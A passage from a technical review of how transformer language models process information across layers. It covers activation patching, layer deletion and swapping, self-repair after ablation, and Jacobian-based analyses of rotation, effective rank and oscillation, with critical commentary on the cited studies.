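Curth and colleagues patch between two versions of a story that differ in one relation. For example, the original might be "Adam has a brother called Ben. Ben has a brother called Carl. Carl has a brother called Dan. Therefore, Dan is Adam's", which a model should complete with "brother". In the changed version, Ben has a father called Carl, so the answer is "uncle".

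The researchers run both versions and save the hidden states. They then run the changed story again, but at one layer and one token they insert the hidden state from the original story and let the model continue from there. Let D be the logit of "brother" minus the logit of "uncle" at the last token. The recovery score is

recovery = max( 0, (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed) )

If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 2.5 after the patch, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

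Patching the embedding of the word "father" gives a score of 1, because it turns the changed story back into the original. Patching the last token after the last layer also gives 1. Scores at the layers in between show how the information moves. A high score at the changed word after layer 10 means the information has not yet left that position, or will be copied from there to the last token later. A high score at the last token after layer 20 means all the information from the changed word that affects the prediction has already arrived. If both scores are low, the information may be on its way through other tokens, such as "Carl".

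The score makes sense only if changing the story changes the model's prediction, so Curth and colleagues kept only stories where it did, whether or not the predictions were correct. In models fine-tuned on these stories, inserting "brother" states into an "uncle" story worked much less well than the reverse. The models had learned to pass on more information about uncles than about brothers, so other tokens in an "uncle" story already held information about the uncle by the time of the patch. A low score therefore doesn't show that the patched position lacked the information. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines patching for any set of layers and positions together, which can help when several places hold the same information.

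### Late layers mostly serve the current prediction

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the updates of later layers changed considerably. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, although it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping one in the first half did.

They then tested how much each layer affects later tokens. They skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on the updates at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. It also affected the predictions at those tokens much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. The 8B and 405B versions showed the same pattern.

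These results suggest that late layers contribute to the output largely independently of each other. Skipping a layer removes its update from the final sum and may also change the updates from the layers above it. If those later updates stay nearly the same, most of the effect on the prediction must come from the missing update. Suppose layers 60 and 61 each raise the logit of "Paris" by 0.5. If they work independently, skipping layer 60 lowers the logit by 0.5 and leaves layer 61's contribution intact. If layer 61 depended on layer 60's update, its contribution would change as well.

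Erasure tests whether late layers still use information from earlier tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a basic arithmetic question, erasing any of the question's tokens affected the answer up to about the middle of the model, but had little effect after that. The results were less clear for a question that required two facts, but erasure in the second half again had little effect. So the second half of these models seems to take little information from earlier tokens and pass little on to later ones.

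The independence of late layers is partly due to the size of their updates, which are small compared with what is already in the stream, so removing one hardly changes the input to the next layers. The relative change also weights all directions equally. If an update of length 10 changes by 1, the score is 0.1, even if the whole change is along the direction of the correct answer's logit. Late layers could therefore affect each other in ways that matter for the output but barely change this score.

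The Qwen 3 models show the same contrast between the halves, but less strongly. In the 32B model, the early layers also seem not to build on what other layers wrote at earlier tokens. Integration across tokens begins only around layer 40, and a single layer combines most of the information from earlier layers and tokens. Csordás and colleagues describe the early layers as accumulating information in the stream for later use, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any one signal grows.

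*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) suggests a possible reason why late layers do little for later tokens. Each hidden state has to both store context for later tokens and predict the next token. In models trained with a separate stack of layers for each job, the prediction stack relied most on the later layers of the context stack, especially at distant positions. Late layers can therefore help later tokens when they don't also have to predict the next token.

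### The four-stage account

In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reported that a transformer's first layer was crucial, but that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text. Image-recognition networks with the same additive design had behaved similarly.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models typically kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. They were most robust to changes in the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some.

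Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements in a larger set of models and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | Probes for word sense do best near the middle, while the logit lens still shows uncertain predictions |
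| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the middle and peak at about 85 per cent of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes obsolete features and suppresses unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last few layers |

The deletion and swap experiments support only part of this account. They show that models are sensitive to changes in the early layers and, in some models, the final layers, but robust to changes in the middle. The border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling falls within this robust middle, so the evidence for it comes instead from neuron counts and the logit lens, which can miss predictions that aren't yet in the output format.

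Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, the final distribution became more concentrated on a few tokens. This is consistent with sharpening in the last stage, but the same would happen if the repeated layers simply boosted the leading token a second time, without suppressing anything.

Csordás and colleagues also question the evidence for the early stage. Attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth, but this could mean that later layers attend further back or to more tokens. Lad and colleagues themselves say that the stage boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

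Swapping tends to do less harm than deletion, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter. To see what this implies, let A(x) and B(x) be the updates that two neighbouring layers write when they read x. Starting from a hidden state h, the results are

normal order: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

A deleted: h + B(h)

If neither layer responds to what the other writes, the first two results are identical, but the third still lacks A(h). A harmless swap therefore shows that the two layers depend little on each other, but the model may still need both. *No Free Swap* (2026) similarly distinguishes exchanging two layers from replacing one with a copy of the other. In every comparison, the exchange disturbed the output no more than the replacement did.

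### Two, three or four stages?

Later studies agree that processing changes with depth but disagree on the number of stages. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* finds three phases. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose three, in which the model first mixes information across tokens, then compresses it, then refines it for the task.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped and repeated blocks of layers in a 36-layer model and found boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers after layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. Repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved it. The early boundary fits the four-stage account, but the small effect of skipping late layers fits it less well, though a late layer may change many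 probabilities without changing which answer is most probable.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, report a transition from processing context to forming predictions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B all 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is", with every starting month and every interval from one to twelve. At each layer, they tried to move the answer to a different month in two ways:

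- **At the input.** They took the average hidden states of two starting months, such as May and June, and added the difference to the hidden state of the month in the prompt.
- **At the output.** They grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, took the difference between two groups' average hidden states at the last token, and added it there.

Changing the input worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the output worked mainly in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the starting month also worked mainly in the first two thirds.

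The experiment shows clearly when each position matters, but it is weaker evidence that the layers switch from one kind of computation to another. Once attention has copied the starting month to the last token, changing the original word can no longer affect the answer. Before then, the last token holds little information about the answer, so the averages for different answers hardly differ and the intervention adds little. Moving the information from one position to the other would produce both curves even if the layers before and after the move worked in the same way.

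Haim and McNamee also found that in late layers the angle between two hidden states reflects how similar their predictions are, while their lengths carry contextual information that does not determine the prediction. This must be true at the last layer because of the final normalisation. For hidden states at identical tokens, the link between geometry and prediction strengthened gradually with depth, without the sharp break that the interventions suggest.

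*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) finds a related change at a similar depth without intervening on the model. It decodes hidden states into words and records how often they match the current token and how often they match the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, the switch from the current token to the next happens at around layer 17 of 26, or 65 per cent of the way up, and other models switch at different depths. Several methods therefore support a late transition to the output, but its position ranges from about half to two thirds of the way up, depending on the model and the measurement.

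### Self-repair

When a layer is removed, later layers may produce different outputs that hide part of the effect of the removal, which researchers call self-repair. A layer is therefore not necessarily redundant just because the model still works without it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. To remove an attention sublayer, they replaced its output with the output it had produced on a different prompt. They compared two quantities:

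- **Direct effect:** how much the sublayer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- **Total effect:** how far that logit falls when they remove the sublayer and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a sublayer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a sublayer may also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention sublayer of layer 18, and the attention sublayer of layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before. Other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it by less.

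In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a sublayer that directly contributed 2 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6, which understates the sublayer's direct contribution. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, which some researchers had suspected was its cause.

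*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot. Part of it came from the model erasing less information once a head was removed, and a small number of neurons did much of that erasing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent compensation is the ordinary behavior of later components rather than a reaction to damage. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the logit of an answer and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what that layer adds. The normal total is 3. If researchers remove the layer, the neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The logit falls by 3 rather than 4, so the neuron seems to have compensated for the loss, although it only followed its usual rule.

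To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to graded strengths λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

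contribution(λ) = own + γ·λ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so those components pushed against the main neurons in normal operation. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Removing part of the stream also makes everything else relatively larger after normalisation, but Ahmad and colleagues found that this accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response.

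This is good evidence that opposition can exist before any intervention. It is unclear how general this opposition is, because the test covered one task at one token, and the researchers had selected components that write words related to truth and falsity.

Both explanations weaken the inference that a layer is redundant if removing it has little effect. The layer may have contributed little, but a later layer may instead have compensated for part of the loss, or other components may already have been cancelling much of the layer's output in the intact model.

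### Damage from unfamiliar hidden states

Removing a layer can also make it look more important than it is, because the layers above then receive hidden states unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone. Lad and colleagues partly attribute the catastrophic effect of deleting the first layer to this. Similarly, setting massive activations to zero damages a model far more than setting them to their averages.

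Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron's activation to zero, a common way to remove its effect, can overshoot by a wide margin. If a neuron has an activation of 10 for a true statement and 8 for the matching false one, then 9 is neutral, and zero is nine times as far from neutral as either normal value. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the true statement strongly towards "false", and for the false statement it greatly strengthens the signal that the researchers meant to remove. Using the neuron's average activation would come closer to neutral here, but it can also overshoot for a pair of statements whose activations lie far from that average.

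### Arithmetic and larger blocks

How dispensable a layer seems also depends on the task. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed single layers from versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing certain layers cut accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80 per cent. On trivia questions, the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent.

This contrast may partly reflect the length of the answers. If removing a layer adds a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 100-token solution will be free of such mistakes only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a three-token answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to rank the options. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to layer removal across more of its depth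 on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, than on a test of common sense. But removing early layers lowered standard accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing layers also damaged performance on 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, so length does not fully explain the damage. The critical layers were deep in Qwen and near the middle in Llama. In the same study, news summaries mostly kept their quality when a single layer was removed, but performance on word problems and programming tasks dropped sharply when particular layers were removed.

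Arithmetic may be sensitive to changes in the layers both because each step needs the result of the one before and because a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, whereas a summary can be worded slightly differently and still be good. A late layer that only adjusts the probabilities of competing digits could therefore be essential for arithmetic even if it doesn't compute any intermediate result.

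Most of these experiments disturb one layer or one pair at a time, and models tolerate larger changes much less well. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) swapped whole blocks of layers. In an ordinary model, swapping single layers did little harm except near the input, but accuracy fell quickly as the blocks got longer, and swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced it to chance. Models that had gained layers gradually during training still performed above chance after the same swap. This suggests that how much a model depends on the order of larger groups of layers is partly a result of how it was trained.

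## Treating depth as time: how layers pass on small changes

Researchers can change a hidden state slightly, rather than replace it whole as patching does, and follow the change from layer to layer. They often treat layers as steps in time and a token's hidden state as a point that moves at each step. They can then use the theory of dynamical systems, which describes pendulums and weather, to study whether small changes grow, die out or circle. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) took this view from neuroscience, where researchers describe the activity of many neurons as a single trajectory.

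Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes the weaknesses of the analogy between depth and time. Each layer has its own weights, whereas a pendulum obeys the same law at every moment. Looped models, which repeat the same layers, fit the analogy better. A forward pass also ends after between 6 and about 100 steps, so ideas about long-run behaviour, such as the state in which a system finally settles, apply only in finite-time versions. The steps are not small either, since a typical middle layer of Pythia-410M turns the hidden state by about 26 degrees.

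### The layer Jacobian in two dimensions

If δ is a small change in h(l−1), the resulting change in h(l) is approximately J(l)·δ, where J(l) is the layer's Jacobian. Because the layer adds its update to the stream,

J(l) = I + R(l)

The identity matrix I passes the change on as it is, through what researchers call the skip connection. R(l) describes how the layer's update responds to the change. Over several layers the Jacobians multiply, so the effect of a change in the embedding on the final hidden state is

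P = J(L) · … · J(2) · J(1)

The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches changes along certain directions. The matrix turns a circle of possible changes into an ellipse, and each singular value is the length of one of the ellipse's half-axes divided by the circle's radius. Each singular value has a read direction, which is the direction of the input change, and a write direction, which is the direction of the resulting output change.

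*Eigenvalues* are the factors by which the matrix multiplies vectors along directions that it maps onto themselves. A rotation leaves no direction in place, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers. In suitable coordinates, a pair a ± bi represents a rotation by the angle whose tangent is b/a, combined with scaling by √(a² + b²).

*Effective rank* estimates how many directions account for most of the stretching. It takes each squared singular value as a share p of their total:

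effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i · log p_i )

| What the matrix does to (x, y) | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch: (3x, y) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1.38 |
| Quarter turn: (−y, x) | i and −i | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Shear: (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.06 and 0.06 | 1.002 |

The stretch and the quarter turn are *normal* matrices, so their eigenvectors are at right angles and the absolute values of their eigenvalues equal their singular values. The shear is non-normal. Judging by its eigenvalues, every change should halve at each step, but a change of length 1 along y first grows to about 4 and falls below 1 only after six steps. You therefore can't tell from eigenvalues alone how strongly a short stack of layers amplifies a change.

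### From rotation to symmetry

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they also analysed the untrained model and an intermediate checkpoint.

The layers are classified by their self-alignment, which measures how much the 64 strongest read directions of a layer's average Jacobian overlap with its 64 strongest write directions. Self-alignment is 1 if both sets span the same space. For unrelated sets, it is about 0.016 in Llama and OLMo, whose streams have 4,096 dimensions, and 0.025 in Gemma, whose stream has 2,560.

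| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In all three trained models, self-alignment rises from the early to the late layers. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a transition from rotation to near-symmetry. A symmetric matrix stretches along perpendicular directions without turning them. In Llama, distortion, measured as the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, is about a million in layers 0 to 4, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and then rises to between 100,000 and a million in the late layers.

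"Rotation" is a misleading name for low self-alignment. The shear in the earlier table has real eigenvalues and rotates nothing, yet the squared overlap between its strongest read and write directions is only 0.06. Conversely, a matrix can rotate changes and still score 1 if it rotates them within a few planes and amplifies those planes most, because it then reads from and writes to the same planes. Fernando and Guitchounts say in the appendix of their 2026 study that normal matrices, which include rotations, score 1. Low self-alignment in early layers therefore means that these layers respond most strongly in directions other than those they read.

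Late layers are nearly symmetric largely because of the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity matrix and analysed R alone, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 throughout Llama, while the size of R relative to J fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. Since R is far from symmetric at every depth, J can become nearly symmetric only because the identity makes up more of it. Fernando and Guitchounts draw the opposite conclusion, that the low self-alignment of R rules out the skip connection as the explanation.

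The residual stream grows longer with depth, which could produce this trend even if late layers computed nothing special. Because of normalisation, the same small change moves a sublayer's input half as far when the stream is twice as long. If everything else stays equal, R shrinks in proportion and J approaches the identity. Untrained OLMo is already close to this limit after the first few layers, so the departure from symmetry in the early and middle layers comes from training.

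These Jacobians also leave out the context. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the hidden state of the last token in each real passage, then fed it into an isolated copy of the layer as if it were the only token, so all the attention weight went to that token. In the original passage, the token would also attend to earlier ones, and a small change in its hidden state could shift that attention. The matrices are exact for the isolated layer but may differ considerably from the Jacobians of the same layer processing the full passage.

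### How many complex eigenvalues would chance produce?

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians are complex. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. The percentage does not support this conclusion, because large random matrices have just as many complex eigenvalues.

Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average, as *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) recounts. For n = 4,096, that is 51 real eigenvalues, so about 98.8 per cent are complex. The paper's variance formula implies that this count typically varies by only about five or six. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, the expected complex share is 98.4 per cent. Trained layers have, if anything, slightly more real eigenvalues than random matrices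 of the same size.

The baseline doesn't require normally distributed entries. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same leading formula for matrices whose entries are all randomly 1 or −1. The skip connection doesn't change the baseline either, because adding the identity raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1, which doesn't affect how many are real.

The number of complex eigenvalues also doesn't measure how far a layer rotates small changes. Fernando and Guitchounts count an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeds one millionth. A pair 1 ± 0.00001i would count, even though a full turn would take more than 600,000 such layers.

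Averaging is another problem, because the eigenvalues of the mean of 1,000 Jacobians can differ greatly from those of any single Jacobian. For example, the shears (x + 2y, y) and (x, y − 2x) have only real eigenvalues, but their average, (x + y, y − x), has eigenvalues 1 ± i and rotates every vector by 45 degrees.

The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative than the number that are complex. In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues beyond the first layer cluster tightly around 1, so these layers barely rotate a small change. In the trained model they spread into broad clouds, so training has made the layers' responses larger and more varied. Showing that training also makes the layers rotate small changes would require comparing these clouds with the clouds for random matrices R of the same size, which also spread out around 1.

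### Why rotating layers need not produce oscillation

If every layer rotated changes by 30 degrees in the same plane, a change would return to its starting direction after twelve layers. A signal carried in this way would oscillate, with its projection on the starting direction going from 1 to −1 and back.

Layers with different weights need not repeat the same turn. If one layer turns a plane by 30 degrees and the next turns it back, both have complex eigenvalues, but their product is the identity. With more dimensions, one layer can turn a change from direction x to y, the next from y to z, and a third from z to w. Each layer makes a quarter turn, but the change's projection on x drops to zero after the first layer and stays there.

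Multiplying small random matrices can make complex eigenvalues, and therefore rotation, less common. A random 2 × 2 Gaussian matrix has complex eigenvalues with probability 0.29, but the product of two such matrices has them with probability only 0.21, according to figures in *Real eigenvalues of non-Gaussian random matrices and their products* (2015). In large random matrices, most eigenvalues are complex both before and after multiplication. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) shows that the number of real eigenvalues of such a product grows only as the square root of the matrix size. A high share of complex eigenvalues in the product of all layers would therefore also be weak evidence of oscillation.

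A Jacobian also describes changes to a hidden state, which can behave differently from the hidden state itself. In a pre-norm model, for example, a sublayer does not respond to a small change in the hidden state's own direction, because normalisation removes that change, even if the sublayer's output is large. A signal already in the stream can rise and fall because of what the layers add to it, and the eigenvalues of their Jacobians would not show this.

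### A product with very few effective directions

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers and found that the product had an effective rank of 6.7, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. The product for Gemma's 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 in the untrained model to about 42 after training.

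The OLMo comparison is the best evidence that training causes the narrowing, because the trained and untrained versions have the same architecture. The drop is about eightfold. Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude, but that fits only a comparison of the trained product with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank is about 4,006. The true drop may be larger than eightfold, because their calculation kept at most 512 directions at each multiplication and so capped the untrained value at 512.

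Effective rank can fall close to 1 without any information being lost. For example, applying the stretch (x, y) → (3x, y) five times multiplies x by 243 and leaves y unchanged. The effective rank falls to 1.0002, but a later layer could still read y if nothing along x drowned it out. Effective rank therefore isn't enough to support Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive from end to end, and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry. The Jacobian also describes only small changes around particular hidden states, while a model can use different directions for different texts.

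Other methods show a similar narrowing. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the nonlinear parts of a model at the values they take for a given text, which makes the model exactly linear for that text. The effective dimension of the combined mapping decreases steadily as more layers are included. The paper measures this dimension by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

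Multiplication itself causes some of the narrowing. Repeated stretching along the same direction compounds, as in the example above, whereas stretching x by 3 and then y by 3 leaves the effective rank at 2. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) derives how, in the general case, the singular values of long products of random layers move apart with depth. Once a few singular values dominate, the product's main write directions depend mostly on the last layers.

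To find out what causes the narrowing in trained models, Fernando and Guitchounts separated each average Jacobian into its eigenvalues and its non-normal part. The Schur decomposition does this by writing

J = Q · (Λ + N) · Q*

Here Λ contains the eigenvalues on its diagonal, N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal, and Q is a change of coordinates that preserves lengths, which Q* reverses. They multiplied N by a factor c at every layer and recomputed the product. For the shear (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y), N is the term 4y. Setting c to 0 leaves (0.5x, 0.5y), which has the same eigenvalues but an effective rank of 2.

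| Model | Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | Unchanged (c = 1) | Doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The unchanged values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from those above because the two calculations build up the product differently.)

In untrained OLMo, changing c made little difference. Replacing N with random matrices of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in trained OLMo, so the narrowing requires the structure that training produced.

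Removing the non-normal part restores OLMo's effective rank almost to its untrained value, which is evidence that this part causes the narrowing there. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Gemma, whose effective ranks rise more than sixfold but only to around 40, so much of the narrowing remains when only the eigenvalues and coordinates are left. The experiment altered a chain of average matrices, not a running model, so it doesn't test Fernando and Guitchounts's suggestion that language modelling depends on the non-normal part.

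### Do layers work along the same directions?

Two studies of whether the layers' Jacobians are coordinated compared different pairs of directions, and their results seem to conflict. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found that the strongest directions of different layers match in more than 30 models. Fernando and Guitchounts found that neighbouring layers in Llama matched at about chance level.

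Aubry and colleagues removed the skip connection and computed how each layer's update at a token responds to a change in that token's hidden state, with the whole prompt in place. They then asked whether the K strongest read and write directions of layer l′ also describe layer l:

A = U(l′)ᵀ · R(l) · V(l′)

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S(l)‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

The columns of V are the read directions, the columns of U are the write directions, and S(l) is the diagonal matrix of layer l's largest singular values, s₁ to s_K. Coupling is 1 if both layers have the same read directions and the same write directions, paired in the same way.

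Fernando and Guitchounts instead compared the write directions of one layer with the read directions of the next. A high value would mean that each layer responds most strongly to the direction the previous layer writes most strongly. These examples, with one strong direction per layer, show that two layers can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

| Two layers | Coupling | Write-to-read alignment | Effect of a change along x |
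|---|---|---|---|
| Both read x and write to y | 1 | 0 | The two responses add up along y |
| One reads x and writes to y, the next reads y and writes to x | 0 | 1 | The next layer turns the first one's response into a further change along x |

Coupling thus concerns layers that do similar work in parallel, as *accumulation* would require, whereas write-to-read alignment concerns layers that work in series. In Llama, this alignment was 1.05 times the chance level with the skip connection and 1.2 times without it. In trained OLMo, it was 2.0 and 3.8 times chance, respectively, and the alignment itself reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 without the skip connection. Training therefore produced some serial coordination in OLMo but little in Llama.

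To explain why the stream lengthens exponentially, Aubry and colleagues go beyond their measurements and assume that each layer's read directions coincide with its write directions. A response of strength s would then multiply a change by 1 + s at every layer. But layers coupled in this way would also have high write-to-read alignment, and the alignment in Llama isn't high. If the read and write directions are at right angles, l coupled layers add only l·s along the write direction, so the response grows linearly. Aubry and colleagues define a second matrix that compares write directions with read directions, but their main results don't use it.

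Their strongest evidence for coupling itself comes from the matrices A. For the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", these matrices have a clear diagonal between layers 9 and 16 in trained models and none in untrained ones. Average coupling also increased throughout the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B and became strongest between nearby layers.

The correlation between coupling and benchmark scores (R² = 0.80) is harder to interpret. If two layers have nothing in common, A is close to zero, but the coupling formula still gives 1 − 1/√K when the K singular values are equal. That is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. Aubry and colleagues set K to a tenth of the stream's width for this comparison, so high coupling may partly reflect a wide stream or nearly equal singular values. They report that width alone predicts benchmark scores less well than coupling does, but the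 spread of the singular values remains a possible explanation.

One of Fernando and Guitchounts' controls suggests that the layers are more coordinated than the write-to-read measure shows. They replaced Q with an independent random change of coordinates at every layer. This preserves each layer's singular values and alters only how the layers are oriented relative to one another. The effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. The trained layers must therefore share some orientation, perhaps the kind that Aubry and colleagues measure.

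Strong serial alignment can destabilize training. If two layers each stretch their strongest direction by M, and the overlap between what one writes and the next reads is a, their product stretches some change by at least aM². In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) saw this overlap rise in a 5-million-parameter model before its gradients exploded and training collapsed. Low write-to-read alignment may therefore help keep deep models trainable.

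Farid followed the combined effect of stretching and alignment through the training of two small Pythia models. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest singular value σ(l) of the Jacobian, using 16-token contexts and eight prompts, and compared these values with the largest singular value of the whole stack:

coherence = log σ(whole stack) / ( log σ(1) + … + log σ(L) )

Coherence is 1 if the change that each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. During training, coherence fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the 6-layer Pythia-70M and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, while the individual layers came to stretch changes more. If the layers of the trained Pythia-70M lined up perfectly, their largest stretches would multiply to a factor of more than 100 million, but the whole stack stretches a change by a factor of at most about a thousand.

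Falling coherence is compatible with the growing coupling that Aubry and colleagues found in larger Pythia models, because the same layers can show both. Suppose that six layers each read x and add 10 times its value to y. Their coupling is perfect. Each layer stretches its strongest direction about tenfold, which would compound to a millionfold over six layers if the directions lined up. But the whole stack maps (x, y) to (x, y + 60x), a stretch of only about 60, so coherence is 0.30.

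Most of the findings would be compatible if layers respond to one shared set of directions and add to another. The evidence is indirect because the studies used different models, contexts and numbers of directions. Computing coupling, write-to-read alignment and coherence from the same Jacobians would test this directly.

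## Evidence for oscillation across depth

A signal oscillates across depth if its value along a fixed direction repeatedly rises and falls by more than noise would produce. The direction has to be the same at every layer because a change in how the signal is represented can look like a reversal.

Researchers also have to choose a direction before testing whether the updates alternate along it. A 32-layer model adds 32 updates to the residual stream at each token, and the stream has perhaps 4,096 dimensions. If these updates are linearly independent, there is always a direction along which their projections alternate between 1 and −1. Finding such a direction in one text is therefore evidence of oscillation only if the updates also alternate along it in other texts.

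### Three tests and their pitfalls

The simplest test counts how often successive layers' contributions have opposite signs, because the signal reverses direction each time. A 32-layer model has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. Random signs would give 15.5 changes on average, so a curve with 15 reversals is consistent with chance. Random signs would give 22 or more changes less than 2 per cent of the time.

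Another test correlates each layer's contribution with the next layer's, which also takes their size into account. Measurement error can look like alternation in this test. Suppose a signal is constant, but the reading at each layer l has its own independent error e(l). Layer l then appears to contribute e(l) − e(l−1), and the next layer appears to contribute e(l+1) − e(l). Because e(l) appears in both with opposite signs, their correlation is −0.5.

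In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) subtracted the weights of neighbouring layers in SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer model, and correlated successive differences. The average correlation for each of seven types of weight matrix was between −0.505 and −0.497. Wietrzykowski interprets this as a "standing wave", in which each layer partly undoes what the previous one did, but layers with unrelated weights of similar size would also give −0.5. The correlations also compare differences between weights, not the layers' contributions to the residual stream.

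Correlating contributions two layers apart helps to separate these cases. The table gives the expected values for 32 layers.

| | Unrelated contributions | Constant signal with measurement error | Perfect alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign changes | 15.5 | 20.7 | 31 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Correlation two layers apart | 0 | 0 | 1 |

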